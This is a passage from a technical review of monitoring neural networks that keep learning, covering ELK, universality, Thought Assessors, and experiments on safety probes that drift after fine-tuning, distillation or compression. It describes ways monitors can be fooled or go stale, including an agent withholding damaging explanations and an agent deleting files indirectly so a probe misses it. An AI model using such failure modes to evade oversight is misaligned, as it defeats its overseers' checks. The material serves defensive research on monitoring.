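The overseer could ask for explanations and reward informative ones. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that the agent then has a reason to withhold a good explanation when it would lower the overseer's opinion of an action. The overseer could also reject everything it doesn't understand. Christiano objects that every action has some consequences nobody understands, and many good actions work for reasons that are hard to discover. A system overseen this strictly would be much less useful than its competitors.

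These arguments concern an overseer that gives rewards. A monitor that only raises alarms puts no such pressure on a network whose weights are fixed. But if the network keeps learning, the alarms can affect what it learns. When the monitor blocks an agent's action, the agent fails at its task, and the next learning step favours actions the monitor didn't block.

### An overseer that knows everything the network knows

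In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tries to define an overseer without this weakness. The definition has to specify what a computation "knows", because a network's knowledge may not appear in its answers. Christiano allows any reasonable way of inferring beliefs from behaviour. If a chess program sacrifices its queen, we can assume that it is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position. If a program prints 1 for a number and would have printed 0 had the number not been prime, we can say it knows that the number is prime.

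He then compares the overseer's beliefs with the computation's from the viewpoint of an outside judge. Write E for the judge's expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the computation's. The overseer's beliefs dominate if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs (with some technical restrictions on Φ). For example, suppose the overseer gives a 30% chance that a file is infected, while the computation's behaviour implies 80%. A judge who learns both figures still settles on 30%, because the judge trusts the overseer to have already taken account of whatever the computation noticed.

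A family of overseers is universal if, for every computation, some overseer in the family dominates that computation. Christiano is mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the computation they oversee. In the practical versions he considers, the overseer also gets help from the computation, such as access to a network's weights and activations throughout training.

The definition requires the overseer to understand what a method has detected whenever the judge has good reason to trust the method, even without knowing why it works. For example, a computation might search through many simple programs, find one that labels thousands of old images correctly, and run it on a new image. Even if nobody knows why the program works, its record is a good reason to believe the result, so the overseer has to understand what the program has detected in the image. Most neural networks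 are like this program.

Christiano calls the definition preliminary and doesn't think any of the practical schemes he lists would be universal without further ideas. Dominance also depends on the judge, who may be wrong to trust the overseer. Universality is more than an alarm needs, because the monitor needs only the network's beliefs that bear on the danger. Universality still requires less than a full understanding of how the network works. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight-line formula to data. It is much easier to run than to do by hand, but it probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

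### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu turned the problem into a concrete training task in ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the camera images and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. The system picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

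A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would still show a diamond, but the predictor may represent the theft internally, because it has to account for the picture to predict the video correctly. The report therefore proposes a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

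At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. One translates the predictor's internal information into answers. The other uses that information to predict what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Video afterwards | Reporter that translates | Reporter that simulates a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
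| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The reporters give different answers only in the last case, so more labels for the other two kinds don't help to tell them apart. People can't label the last case correctly if the trick fools them. The builders could stage thefts with pictures and label those, which would rule out a reporter that simulates a person who has never heard of the trick, but not one that simulates a person who knows that trick and would be fooled by a different one.

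The builders also can't rely on a preference for simpler reporters to produce a translator, because the translator may be the more complicated reporter. If the predictor represents the world in terms very different from ours, a translator has to map those terms onto words like "diamond" and "vault". The report considers several training methods that might favour translation and finds none that works in every conceivable case. Its standard is deliberately strict, since one plausible account of how a method could go wrong is enough to count the method as a failure. A method could fail this test and still work on most real networks.

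A probe is a very small reporter that answers one question. It has too few weights to simulate a person by itself. But if the network already represents how a reader would judge a request, a probe trained on people's labels might detect that judgement instead of actual harm, and its error rates on the labelled examples could still be very low.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

In ARC's example, people know what to ask. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn as a brain does, argues in work last revised in March 2026 that with continual learning they would not. A brain keeps forming concepts throughout life, and Byrnes expects any AI that resembles one to do the same and to invent some concepts that have no counterpart in human language. Reading its activations would be like using a complete record of the connections in the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's brain during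 a game to judge how well he was playing.

This means the builders' list of things for the monitor to watch for becomes incomplete. They can collect examples of fraud because they already have the concept, but they can't collect examples of a strategy the learner will invent next month. Even the concepts on their list can shift. Byrnes warns that if engineers freeze a classifier while the learner's picture of the world keeps changing, the classifier may come to respond to something unrelated to its original subject.

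His partial answer is a set of predictors he calls Thought Assessors. Each can read any variable inside the learner and forecasts one particular signal. The idea comes from his theory of the brain, in which such circuits learn to predict events like a sweet taste or a release of stress hormones. Taste buds and glands later supply the true values, and the predictors learn from their errors. The brain's fixed, inborn circuits can therefore respond to a thought about sweets without understanding it, because they need only the prediction that a sweet taste is coming soon.

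The small network from the first section shows how an assessor could keep up with learning. Its probe gave an input of 2 a score of 0.60 before the learning step and 0.78 after it. Suppose the assessor starts with the probe's weights, 0.4 and 0.1, and a later signal shows that the right value is still 0.60. The error is −0.18. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the new activations of 1.4 and 2.2, the assessor's weights change by −0.025 and −0.040, and its score for the same input falls to 0.66. This single update removes about two thirds of the error without anyone having to work out how the network's coordinates moved.

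Byrnes imagines giving an AI assessors for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and perhaps 30,000 more, one for every word in the dictionary, so that programmers could see roughly what the system is thinking about. People could train the assessors by showing the AI labeled videos, and show the videos again from time to time as its concepts change.

The weak point is that an assessor for honesty has no reliable source of true values to learn from. A taste bud detects sugar whether or not anyone understands the situation, but no sensor detects honesty that way. Training an assessor on videos of one person deceiving another teaches it to recognise deception between other people, which may not transfer to deception by the AI itself. If people label the AI's own statements instead, they can mark only the lies they catch, so the assessor may learn to predict whether the AI will be caught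 rather than whether it is lying. ARC's reporter has the same ambiguity.

Byrnes offers this as a tentative idea for a kind of system that nobody has built, and he is pessimistic about finding a solution that deserves real confidence. He is more hopeful about the modest task of detecting when the learner has entered a situation in which its concepts no longer work well. A simple program might do this even if neither the program nor its users can tell what the learner is thinking. ARC hopes to build an explanation of the network step by step as the network trains.

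### Checking without understanding

Checking an answer is often far easier than finding it, which counts against all these arguments. Factoring 8,051 by trial division means trying the 23 primes up to 83, but anyone given the factors 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication. Computer scientists call such extra information a certificate. The stored ranges that Cheng and Yan use to re-check an updated network, one layer at a time, are also a certificate.

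George Necula built a security method on this principle in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys the user's safety rules, and the user's computer verifies the proof with a small checker before running the program. The checker doesn't need to know how the supplier found the proof. A learning system could likewise attach a proof to each action or weight update. The same small checker would be enough however capable the learner became, and it wouldn't need to read the network's activations.

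An input that makes a network exceed its limit is a short proof of danger, but nobody knows a kind of safety proof that is always short. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek found an extreme example of this difference in a mathematical problem. They asked whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can each be coloured red or blue so that no three of them with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. A list of colours proves that this is possible for n up to 7,824, but their proof that it is impossible for n = 7,825 took up about 200 terabytes.

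If nobody can state a danger precisely, as with dishonest medical advice, nobody can prove that an action avoids it. People instead check a surrogate, such as a video of the diamond. The thief's picture can fool them because the video doesn't prove that the diamond is there. A monitor that blocked every action without a proof would also block all honest advice.

*AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to check answers to harder questions. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and point out each other's errors, and a weaker judge decides between them. If both argue perfectly, the judge can settle many questions for which no short certificate is known. But the second debater must be good enough to find the first one's errors, so the monitoring system is no longer small.

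### Four levels of interpretation

The arguments differ widely in how much interpretation they require. Shields and certificate checkers don't need to interpret the network at all. For monitors that read activations, there are four levels of interpretation, each more demanding than the last.

| Level | What the builders need | What can defeat the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical normality | A record of activations in normal operation, without labels | Harm that produces ordinary activations, or learning that makes ordinary inputs look unusual |
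| One labelled distinction | Examples of both sides with correct labels | An update that changes how the network encodes the distinction, or cases that fool the people who label |
| Translation of new concepts | A reporter that answers truthfully about things nobody has labelled | A reporter that says what a person would believe |
| Full explanation | An account of how the weights produce the network's behaviour | The size of the network, and updates that make the account out of date |

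Even the lowest level depends on the weights. For the five harmless requests in the first section, the first middle neuron's activation was between 0.2 and 1.3. A monitor that accepts only this range would flag two of those requests after the learning step, because their activations rise to 1.4 and 1.82. But the monitor needs no labels, so its builders can record a new range whenever they are confident that the network is working normally.

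The level a monitor needs depends on the danger. The lowest level may be enough to detect a broken sensor. Detecting a known kind of misuse, such as requests for help with fraud, requires one labelled distinction. Translation is necessary when the network may find a harmful method that its builders haven't thought of and whose effects they wouldn't recognise. None of the arguments above shows that an alarm requires a full explanation. A full explanation would instead be useful for predicting what the network will do with inputs it has never received.

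Learning can also move a danger from one level to another. Suppose a probe detects when a programming agent is about to delete files without permission. The agent then learns that it can free up space by changing the settings of a backup tool, which later deletes the files. The old probe may still respond if the network represents this as another way of deleting files, but it probably won't if the network represents it as a change of settings. In that case, the probe's builders also have no examples of the new method to train a new probe on.

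## Experiments on probes left unchanged after a model update

To test whether an old probe still works after an update, engineers can train it on one version of a network, run the same labelled prompts through that version and the next, and compare the probe's scores. The probe can fail in more than one way, and a calculation with idealised scores shows why the type of failure matters.

### Rotated activations and shifted scores

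Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages of the two groups are d apart. If we draw one request from each group at random, the difference between their scores has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the probability that the harmful request scores higher, so

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For d = 4, the AUC is 0.998.

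A probe measures position along a single direction in activation space. If an update rotates the two groups by an angle θ away from that direction, the gap along it shrinks from d to d cos θ, provided the groups are equally spread out in every direction. Tsatsos (2026) derives this rule and compares real models with it in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. The last column of the table shows how many harmful requests the probe would catch if engineers reset the threshold after each rotation to flag 1% of harmless requests.

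| Rotation | Gap along the probe | AUC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 0.998 | 95% |
| 30° | 3.46 | 0.993 | 87% |
| 60° | 2.00 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 90° | 0 | 0.5 | 1% |

An AUC of 0.92 still looks respectable, but by then the probe misses almost two thirds of the harmful requests.

An update could also raise every score by 1.3 standard deviations without rotating anything. Before the update, the threshold was 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score, and 1% of harmless requests exceeded it. Afterward, it would be only 1.03 above the new average, and 15% would exceed it. The AUC would still be 0.998, because every score moved by the same amount. Lowering every score by 1.3 standard deviations would almost eliminate false alarms, but the probe would then catch only 65% of harmful requests, down from 95%.

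Engineers can undo the shift completely by moving the threshold by 1.3. They can't undo the 60-degree rotation that way, because the scores of the two groups now overlap more. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) reports the same difference in artificial scores. A shift lowered the share of correct verdicts from 73.5% to 55.0% without changing the AUC. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the loss when the signal weakened relative to the noise. To tell the two apart, Varshney recommends fitting a line that predicts the updated scores from the old scores of the same prompts. A pure shift moves this line up or down, while a weaker signal makes it flatter.

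### Drift and erasure

The rotation and the shift are both examples of drift. In both, the updated network still separates harmful from harmless requests by 4 standard deviations, but the old probe no longer classifies the requests correctly. In erasure, the separation disappears from the activations, and no repair to the probe can restore it.

Engineers can test whether drift caused a probe to fail by refitting it with labelled examples from the updated network. If the refitted probe works as well as the old one did before the update, the problem was drift. If it doesn't, the network may no longer encode the difference between the labelled classes, or it may now encode it in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

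### Compression and fine-tuning

Duan carried out the broadest of these tests on two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, which have about 2 and 7 billion weights. Four monitors looked for harmful requests, personal data, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse as opposed to harmless ones that resemble them. The twelve updates were:

- five kinds of compression;
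- three adapters, trained for general instructions, safer refusals and the removal of personal data;
- the same three adapters added into the model's weights;
- a safety adapter trained on a compressed model.

Duan read the activations at six layers and trained five probes per layer, each on a different sample of the data. Three of the compressed versions were not available for Gemma, which left 2,520 tests. These tests cover only 21 updated models, so they provide much less evidence than 2,520 independent tests would.

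Duan counted a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Adapter added into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| Adapter on a compressed model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

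Merging the adapter into the weights made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the changed computation and not from how the operator runs the adapter. The contrast with compression also doesn't depend on the exact threshold Duan chose for a large drop. At any threshold from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of large drops stayed below 7% for compression and above 35% for fine-tuning.

Duan's explanation is that compression is meant to keep the network's outputs the same, which usually keeps the activations similar too, whereas fine-tuning is not. This explanation doesn't cover methods like QuaRot, which keep the outputs the same by design but rotate the activations. An old probe could fail completely on a rotated model, and none of Duan's five kinds of compression rotates the activations.

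Compression can still move the activations slightly. Varshney simulated compression on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights and measured the direction from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones. Storing the weights with 4 bits each turned this direction by about 15 degrees. Part of that angle is sampling error, because even within the same compressed model, estimates from separate halves of the data differ by about 11 degrees. With 8 bits, Varshney detected no movement. Under the cosine rule, a rotation of 15 degrees would leave 97% of the gap between the groups, which fits the small changes in Duan's results.

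### Some monitors fail more often than others

In Duan's tests, the probes for personal data had large drops in 57% of cases and failed in 28%. Large drops were less common for harmful requests (36%), high-stakes situations (21%) and requests to refuse (8%). The personal-data probes were also the weakest before the updates, with a median AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.99 for the refusal probes.

Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the model to handle personal data differently, which may explain part of the damage. But training on a behaviour doesn't always break the probe that monitors it. The refusal probes stayed comparatively stable even when an adapter changed how the model refuses.

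The AUC again understates the loss. For high-stakes situations, the median fall in AUC was only 0.014, but the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. The second figure is imprecise because Duan used at most about 150 harmless test prompts for each monitor, and 1% of those is one or two prompts.

Duan then refitted probes on the updated models in 42 of the tests. The refitted probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUC, so most of the loss was due to drift. Separate training runs of the safety adapter produced similar drops, so one unusual adapter is unlikely to have caused them.

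Duan also tried to predict how much an update would damage the probes before testing them on the updated model. The predictor used the kind of update, the layer, the quality of the old probe and how clearly the old activations separated the groups. If engineers have time to re-test only 30% of the probes, choosing them by predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than simpler methods. On a model it had not seen, the predictor was only slightly better than a lookup table of past averages, as expected with only two models to learn from.

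### Realigning the activations

Refitting needs labelled examples every time. Realignment needs only prompts without labels, and it keeps the old probe:

1. Run the same prompts through the old and the updated network and record both sets of activations.
2. Find a matrix A that turns the updated activations into the old ones as closely as possible.
3. For each new request, multiply the updated activations by A and give the result to the old probe.

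In the small network from the first section, the learning step raised the middle weights from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.7 and 1.1. Realignment would multiply the new activations by 0.5/0.7 and 1.0/1.1. An input of 2 would then give 1.0 and 2.0 again instead of 1.4 and 2.2, and the probe's score would return from 0.78 to 0.60. In a large network, A can only approximate the change. The operator also has to keep the old network or a record of its activations.

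Duan tried realignment in 216 tests with three fine-tuning updates. The old probe was still good enough in 105 of them, and realignment repaired it in the other 111. The AUC of the personal-data probes fell from 0.855 by 0.13 to 0.15 after the updates, and realignment returned it to between 0.853 and 0.861. When Duan matched the wrong pairs of activations or used a random rotation, the probes became much worse, so the repair depended on learning the correct map. The standard for success was lenient, since a repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUC or raised the AUC above 0.70.

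Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the map by changing the probe's input. They choose several hundred fixed prompts, called anchors, and describe each request by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors. These angles stay the same if an update rotates all the activations together. After an update, the operator only has to run the anchors through the new network once, without labels.

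The angles preserve most of the information. In one test for unsafe answers, the AUC was 0.949 with anchors and 0.965 with ordinary activations. When Bakker and Louizos moved probes between separately trained language models, the probes kept, on average, at least 85% of their AUC above chance, which would mean a drop from 0.95 to about 0.88. They also report that anchored probes degrade less than ordinary ones after updates. But some transfers fail even though the new model still makes the distinction. On one set of trivia questions, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725 when the probe moved to other models.

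### When the threshold stays the same

These repairs are meant to restore the order of the scores. Shire and Kim instead tested whether a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts still flags 1% after an update. They used 16 public updates of language models with up to 9 billion weights and tested two of the updates on a second set of prompts, for 18 comparisons in total. They counted the threshold as failed if the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

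Nine comparisons began with base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. Most of these updates turned the base model into a chat model. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The other nine updates were mostly new versions of chat models or later steps in their training. The rate doubled in two of these, fell by more than half in one and stayed within the limits in six. By Duan's criteria, which use only the AUC, none of the 18 probes had a large drop or failed.

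The worst case from the first section, in which the false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 15%, occurred when the base version of Mistral-7B was turned into a chat model. Scores on harmful prompts rose too, so the probe caught 79% of them instead of 40%. Updating the chat model to its next version had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell to roughly a twentieth of its previous value, and the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%, although the AUC barely changed (from 0.978 to 0.973). Operators would probably notice a large increase in false alarms sooner than a drop in the number of harmful prompts caught.

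False alarms also occurred on a different kind of prompt from the one used to set the threshold. Shire and Kim tried 250 harmless requests from the public XSTest collection that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" At one middle layer of the Mistral model, the probe flagged 5% of these requests before the update and 48% after it.

The experiment can't show that turning a base model into a chat model is the most dangerous kind of update, because Shire and Kim gave the models in the first group plain text, while most of those in the second received the special formatting of their chat products. When they instead read the activations at the last position of each formatted prompt, three comparisons in the second group changed category.

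A separate experiment on the Mistral base model gives cleaner evidence about the effect of training content. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with safety examples. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training moved harmless prompts towards the side the probe classifies as harmful. They trained only one adapter on each set, so another run could give different numbers.

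### Checking and re-setting the threshold

An operator can detect this failure without new labels by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. After an update, the operator runs them through the new network and counts the alarms.

Shire and Kim also estimate the change from the average and the spread of the harmless scores. If the average moves from μ₀ to μ₁, the standard deviation from σ₀ to σ₁, and T is the old threshold, they calculate

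G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

G estimates the factor by which the false-positive rate has changed. The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

The spread of harmless scores matters because only the highest ones cross the threshold. If the average rises by 0.5 and the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.3, a false-positive rate of 1% becomes 8%. The rise in the average alone would make it 3.4%. In 63 comparisons from the second group of updates, changes in the average and the spread together accounted for the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for the change in the average alone.

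Shire and Kim tested several checks on 156 combinations of updates and layers from the first group.

| Check | Failed thresholds it detected | Working thresholds it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the average and spread (G) | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of alarms | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |
| Duan's criteria for the AUC | 1.9% | 100% |

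The direct count does about as well as the formula and is easier to explain. The general test finds slightly more failures but raises an alarm for almost half of the thresholds that still work.

If a check finds a problem, the operator can set a new threshold from the updated scores of the same harmless prompts. In the small network from the first section, a threshold of 0.65 flagged one of the five harmless requests before the learning step and two after it. Raising the threshold to 0.85 brings the number of false alarms back to one and still catches three of the four harmful requests, as before the learning step.

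In Shire and Kim's first group, resetting the threshold with 1,000 stored prompts was enough to bring the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in every comparison. The probe can still catch fewer harmful prompts than it did before the update. On the updated Mistral model, it caught 35% after the reset, down from 40% before the update, and 63%, down from 71%, on the second set of prompts. In the other comparisons, it caught about as many as before or more. Stored prompts also become less useful as people start to use the network in new ways, because they don't represent the new requests that the threshold has to suit.

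### Why the studies disagree about realignment

Duan found that realignment repaired every probe that needed it, but Shire and Kim found that it often leaves the threshold wrong. On their 18 comparisons and nine fine-tuned versions of Mistral, they tried a general linear map, fitted by ridge regression to discourage large numbers in the matrix, and a restricted map that could only rotate or reflect the activations. The false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the general map and in 13 with the restricted one. The AUC met Duan's criteria in every case with both maps.

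Both findings can be true because a map can restore the order of the scores without restoring their exact values. Realignment minimises the average error over all the activations, but the false-positive rate depends on the highest 1% of harmless scores. Suppose the realigned scores have the right average but are 15% less spread out than the old ones. The order and therefore the AUC are unchanged, but the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.3%. This may partly explain the findings in real models, though Shire and Kim wrongly predicted how much each map would narrow the scores.

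An operator who realigns a probe should therefore also measure the false-positive rate and, if necessary, set a new threshold. A new threshold is enough on its own when only the old threshold has failed, as in most of Shire and Kim's comparisons. Realignment or refitting is needed when the probe no longer ranks harmful and harmless requests correctly.

The reported changes in AUC also differ, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Shire and Kim found a median fall of about 0.009 on the models they fine-tuned themselves, whereas Duan found a fall of 0.037 for separate adapters. Shire and Kim trained each probe on 3,200 prompts, averaged the activations over the prompt and chose the layer that worked best before the update. Duan used at most 700 training prompts, read only the last position and included six layers whether or not they worked best. Shire and Kim saw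 falls of up to 0.106 at layers they hadn't chosen in their main comparisons. Bakker and Louizos found average falls of 0.051 to 0.097 across the layers of two Qwen models. A well-chosen layer may therefore make a probe more robust, but no experiment has changed only the layer.

### Probes on distilled models

Tsatsos tested larger changes by training probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights and applying them to two successors of each. One was the developer's chat model. The other was a distilled model, meaning one trained on text written by a stronger model. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained each distilled model on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1.

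Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, which pairs harmless requests with dangerous ones that use the same alarming words. He divided the prompts into eight groups by type and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. Distillation rotated the direction from safe to unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.010. For the chat models, the rotation was 17 to 34 degrees and the AUC changed by −0.006 to +0.027. On prompts from other public collections, the AUC changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

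The cosine rule explains much of this stability. A probe trained directly on the distilled Llama model had an AUC of 0.930, equivalent to a gap of 2.09 standard deviations. Rotating such a probe by 35 degrees should reduce the gap to 1.71 and the AUC to about 0.89. The old probe's AUC was 0.897. Across the four distilled models, old probes kept 88% to 98% of the gap, more than the 82% to 86% predicted by the rule. This may be because part of the rotation is in directions that don't affect the probe's output, although the uncertainty for each model is large.

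The angle is therefore a poor warning sign. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one from short to long prompts, rotated by comparable amounts. Shire and Kim reached a similar conclusion using a general measure of similarity between two networks' activations. Between two versions of Llama, the measure never fell below 0.993 on a scale where 1 means identical, but the false-positive rate at the probe's layer more than tripled.

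Tsatsos's results look more encouraging than Duan's, perhaps partly because of the distinction the probes monitored. Duan's refusal probes, which also used XSTest, were the most stable of the four kinds tested. Neither result implies that a probe for personal data would still work after distillation.

The thresholds also transferred less well than the AUC. At the default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% when run on the distilled models. The threshold was not set for a particular false-positive rate, so this test is looser than Shire and Kim's, but it shows the same problem.

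Even before any update, the probes responded partly to how dangerous a request sounded. On XSTest, they beat a simple text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC, but on the separate prompts the margin was sometimes only 0.03. A probe that still works after an update may therefore still have this weakness.

### Updates that change what the network believes

A probe can have a low AUC after an update even when it reads the network correctly. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained language models on invented documents that described people, companies and products as real. As a side effect, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. The probability it gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%.

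Nutter and colleagues had also trained probes on the original model to tell true statements from false ones. On statements about whether things exist, the AUC of these probes fell from 0.84 to 0.65 after the update. It fell only to 0.75 when they trained the changes on the base model and then added them to the chat model. On a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the AUC stayed between 0.82 and 0.83 with either method.

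Some of the loss on the Qwen model could be ordinary drift. But if the model now believes that Harry Potter exists, a probe that correctly reports this belief is scored as wrong. Realignment could make matters worse by mapping the new activations back towards the old belief. Engineers need a separate measurement of the network's beliefs, such as its answers to direct questions, to decide whether to repair the probe.

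### From one update to many

All these experiments compare a network before an update with the same network after it. Shire and Kim followed two models through several stages of training, but they fitted a new probe before each stage. Duan, Shire and Kim, and Tsatsos used only open models with at most 32 billion weights, whereas companies that use probes in commercial products usually run larger, closed ones. The results also provide little evidence about networks that learn by trial and error. Tsatsos looked at four public models trained this way, one from each of his base models, but left them out because their activations had hardly changed.

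A test of one update can miss a problem that builds up over many small ones. Suppose each update raises every score by 0.1 standard deviations. The first increases the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.3%, which would not alarm any operator. After 13 updates, the rate is 15%. At Cursor's pace of one update every five hours, 13 updates would take less than three days.

A check that compares each version only with the one before would never detect a doubling, because the rate rises by no more than 30% at a time, so the operator has to compare every version with the original target. Errors in a realignment map fitted between one version and the next would also carry over into the following map. Fitting each new version to the activations of the original network avoids this, but the two networks diverge as learning continues, and a single linear map may eventually fit poorly.

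## Monitors that are refitted while the network trains

An operator can stop small errors from building up by updating the monitor along with the network. Researchers first tried this with image classifiers, where the monitor has to detect pictures that fit none of the classes in the training data, a simpler task than detecting harm. For example, a classifier that has learned only the digits 0 to 4 still labels a picture of a 7 as one of those digits, and the monitor has to flag it.

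### Activation patterns and boxes

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2019), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded each training image's neuron activations as a pattern of ones and zeros, with 1 for a positive activation and 0 for any other. For each class, their monitor stores the patterns of all correctly classified training images. It also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few neurons. For example, if it stores 1011 and allows one difference, it also accepts 0011, 1111, 1001 and 1010. In their tests, the monitor flagged a significant share of the network's mistakes and raised few false alarms.

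An on/off pattern ignores how active a neuron is. The learning step in the first section raised the small network's middle activations from 1.0 and 2.0 to 1.4 and 2.2, but both neurons stayed on, so this monitor's verdict would not have changed. The monitor therefore tolerates small updates, but it also misses any failure that changes only the size of the activations.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, recorded the lowest and highest activation of each neuron instead. In their two-neuron example, four training inputs of one class produce the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The smallest box around these points runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. A new input at (0.45, 0.50) falls inside the box and passes. An input at (0.55, 0.48) raises an alarm because its first activation is above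 0.52, although the second is within range. If the examples of a class form several groups, the monitor draws a box around each group, so the empty space between groups stays outside the boxes.

The monitor stores only two numbers per neuron for each box, and it took less than a millisecond per image. Cheng and colleagues had stored their patterns in binary decision diagrams, a compressed format for large sets of ones and zeros. When Henzinger and colleagues tried this on a layer with 84 neurons, their computer ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023), an overview of such monitors, describes later versions that count the neurons that differ instead of using the diagrams.

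A box that fits its examples tightly raises false alarms on harmless inputs just outside it. For a network that had learned five of the ten digits, enlarging every box by 9% removed all false alarms on the test images. More examples also help, but they can only enlarge a box, so each round of further training makes the monitor accept more inputs.

### Active monitoring

A fixed box becomes outdated once the network learns new classes. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, therefore let the monitor change during operation, with a person supplying the correct labels. They first replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance. If a box has its centre at c and extends by rᵢ on either side for neuron i, the distance of the activations p is

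d = maxᵢ |pᵢ − cᵢ| / rᵢ.

The box above has its middle at (0.41, 0.48) and half-widths of 0.11 and 0.03. The input at (0.55, 0.48) has a distance of 0.14/0.11 = 1.27, and the one at (0.45, 0.50) has a distance of 0.67. Lukina and colleagues measure from the average of the examples rather than the middle of the box, and the two can differ slightly. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1 for every class.

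The procedure then runs as follows:

1. The network classifies an input, and the monitor measures the distance to the nearest box of the predicted class.
2. If the distance is within the threshold, the prediction stands.
3. Otherwise, a person labels the input, and the program adds it to the training data.
4. If the person agrees with the network, the alarm was false. Once fewer than 90% of alarms are correct, the program moves the centres of the boxes to fit the new data and raises the threshold.
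5. If the person disagrees, the alarm was correct. The program retrains the last part of the network once it has enough examples of a new class, or once accuracy falls below 95% of its original value. It then fits the monitor to the retrained network.

"Enough" usually means 5% of the average number of training examples per class, or about 300 images for handwritten digits. The same number controls how far a false alarm moves the threshold. If m is the number needed to learn a class and n is the number of labelled examples of the predicted class so far, the new threshold is

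d* + (d − d*) × m/n.

With m = 300 and n = 600, a false alarm at a distance of 1.27 raises the threshold from 1 to 1.14. As n grows, a single odd image has less effect.

Lukina and colleagues tested this on five image datasets. The networks had learned half the classes in advance, and the other half appeared during operation. Three simpler monitors went through the same retraining with the same limit on labels. One used fixed boxes, one raised an alarm when the network's confidence fell below 0.9, and one chose images at random. The table gives the share of alarms that were correct.

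| Images | Label limit | Adaptive monitor | Fixed boxes | Network's confidence | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | **81%** | 60% | 71% | 48% |
| Clothing | 3,000 | **74%** | 54% | 70% | 50% |
| Animals and vehicles | 2,500 | **75%** | 61% | 53% | 41% |
| Traffic signs | 1,960 | 67% | 70% | **75%** | 29% |
| Letters and digits | 11,280 | **81%** | 71% | 69% | 39% |

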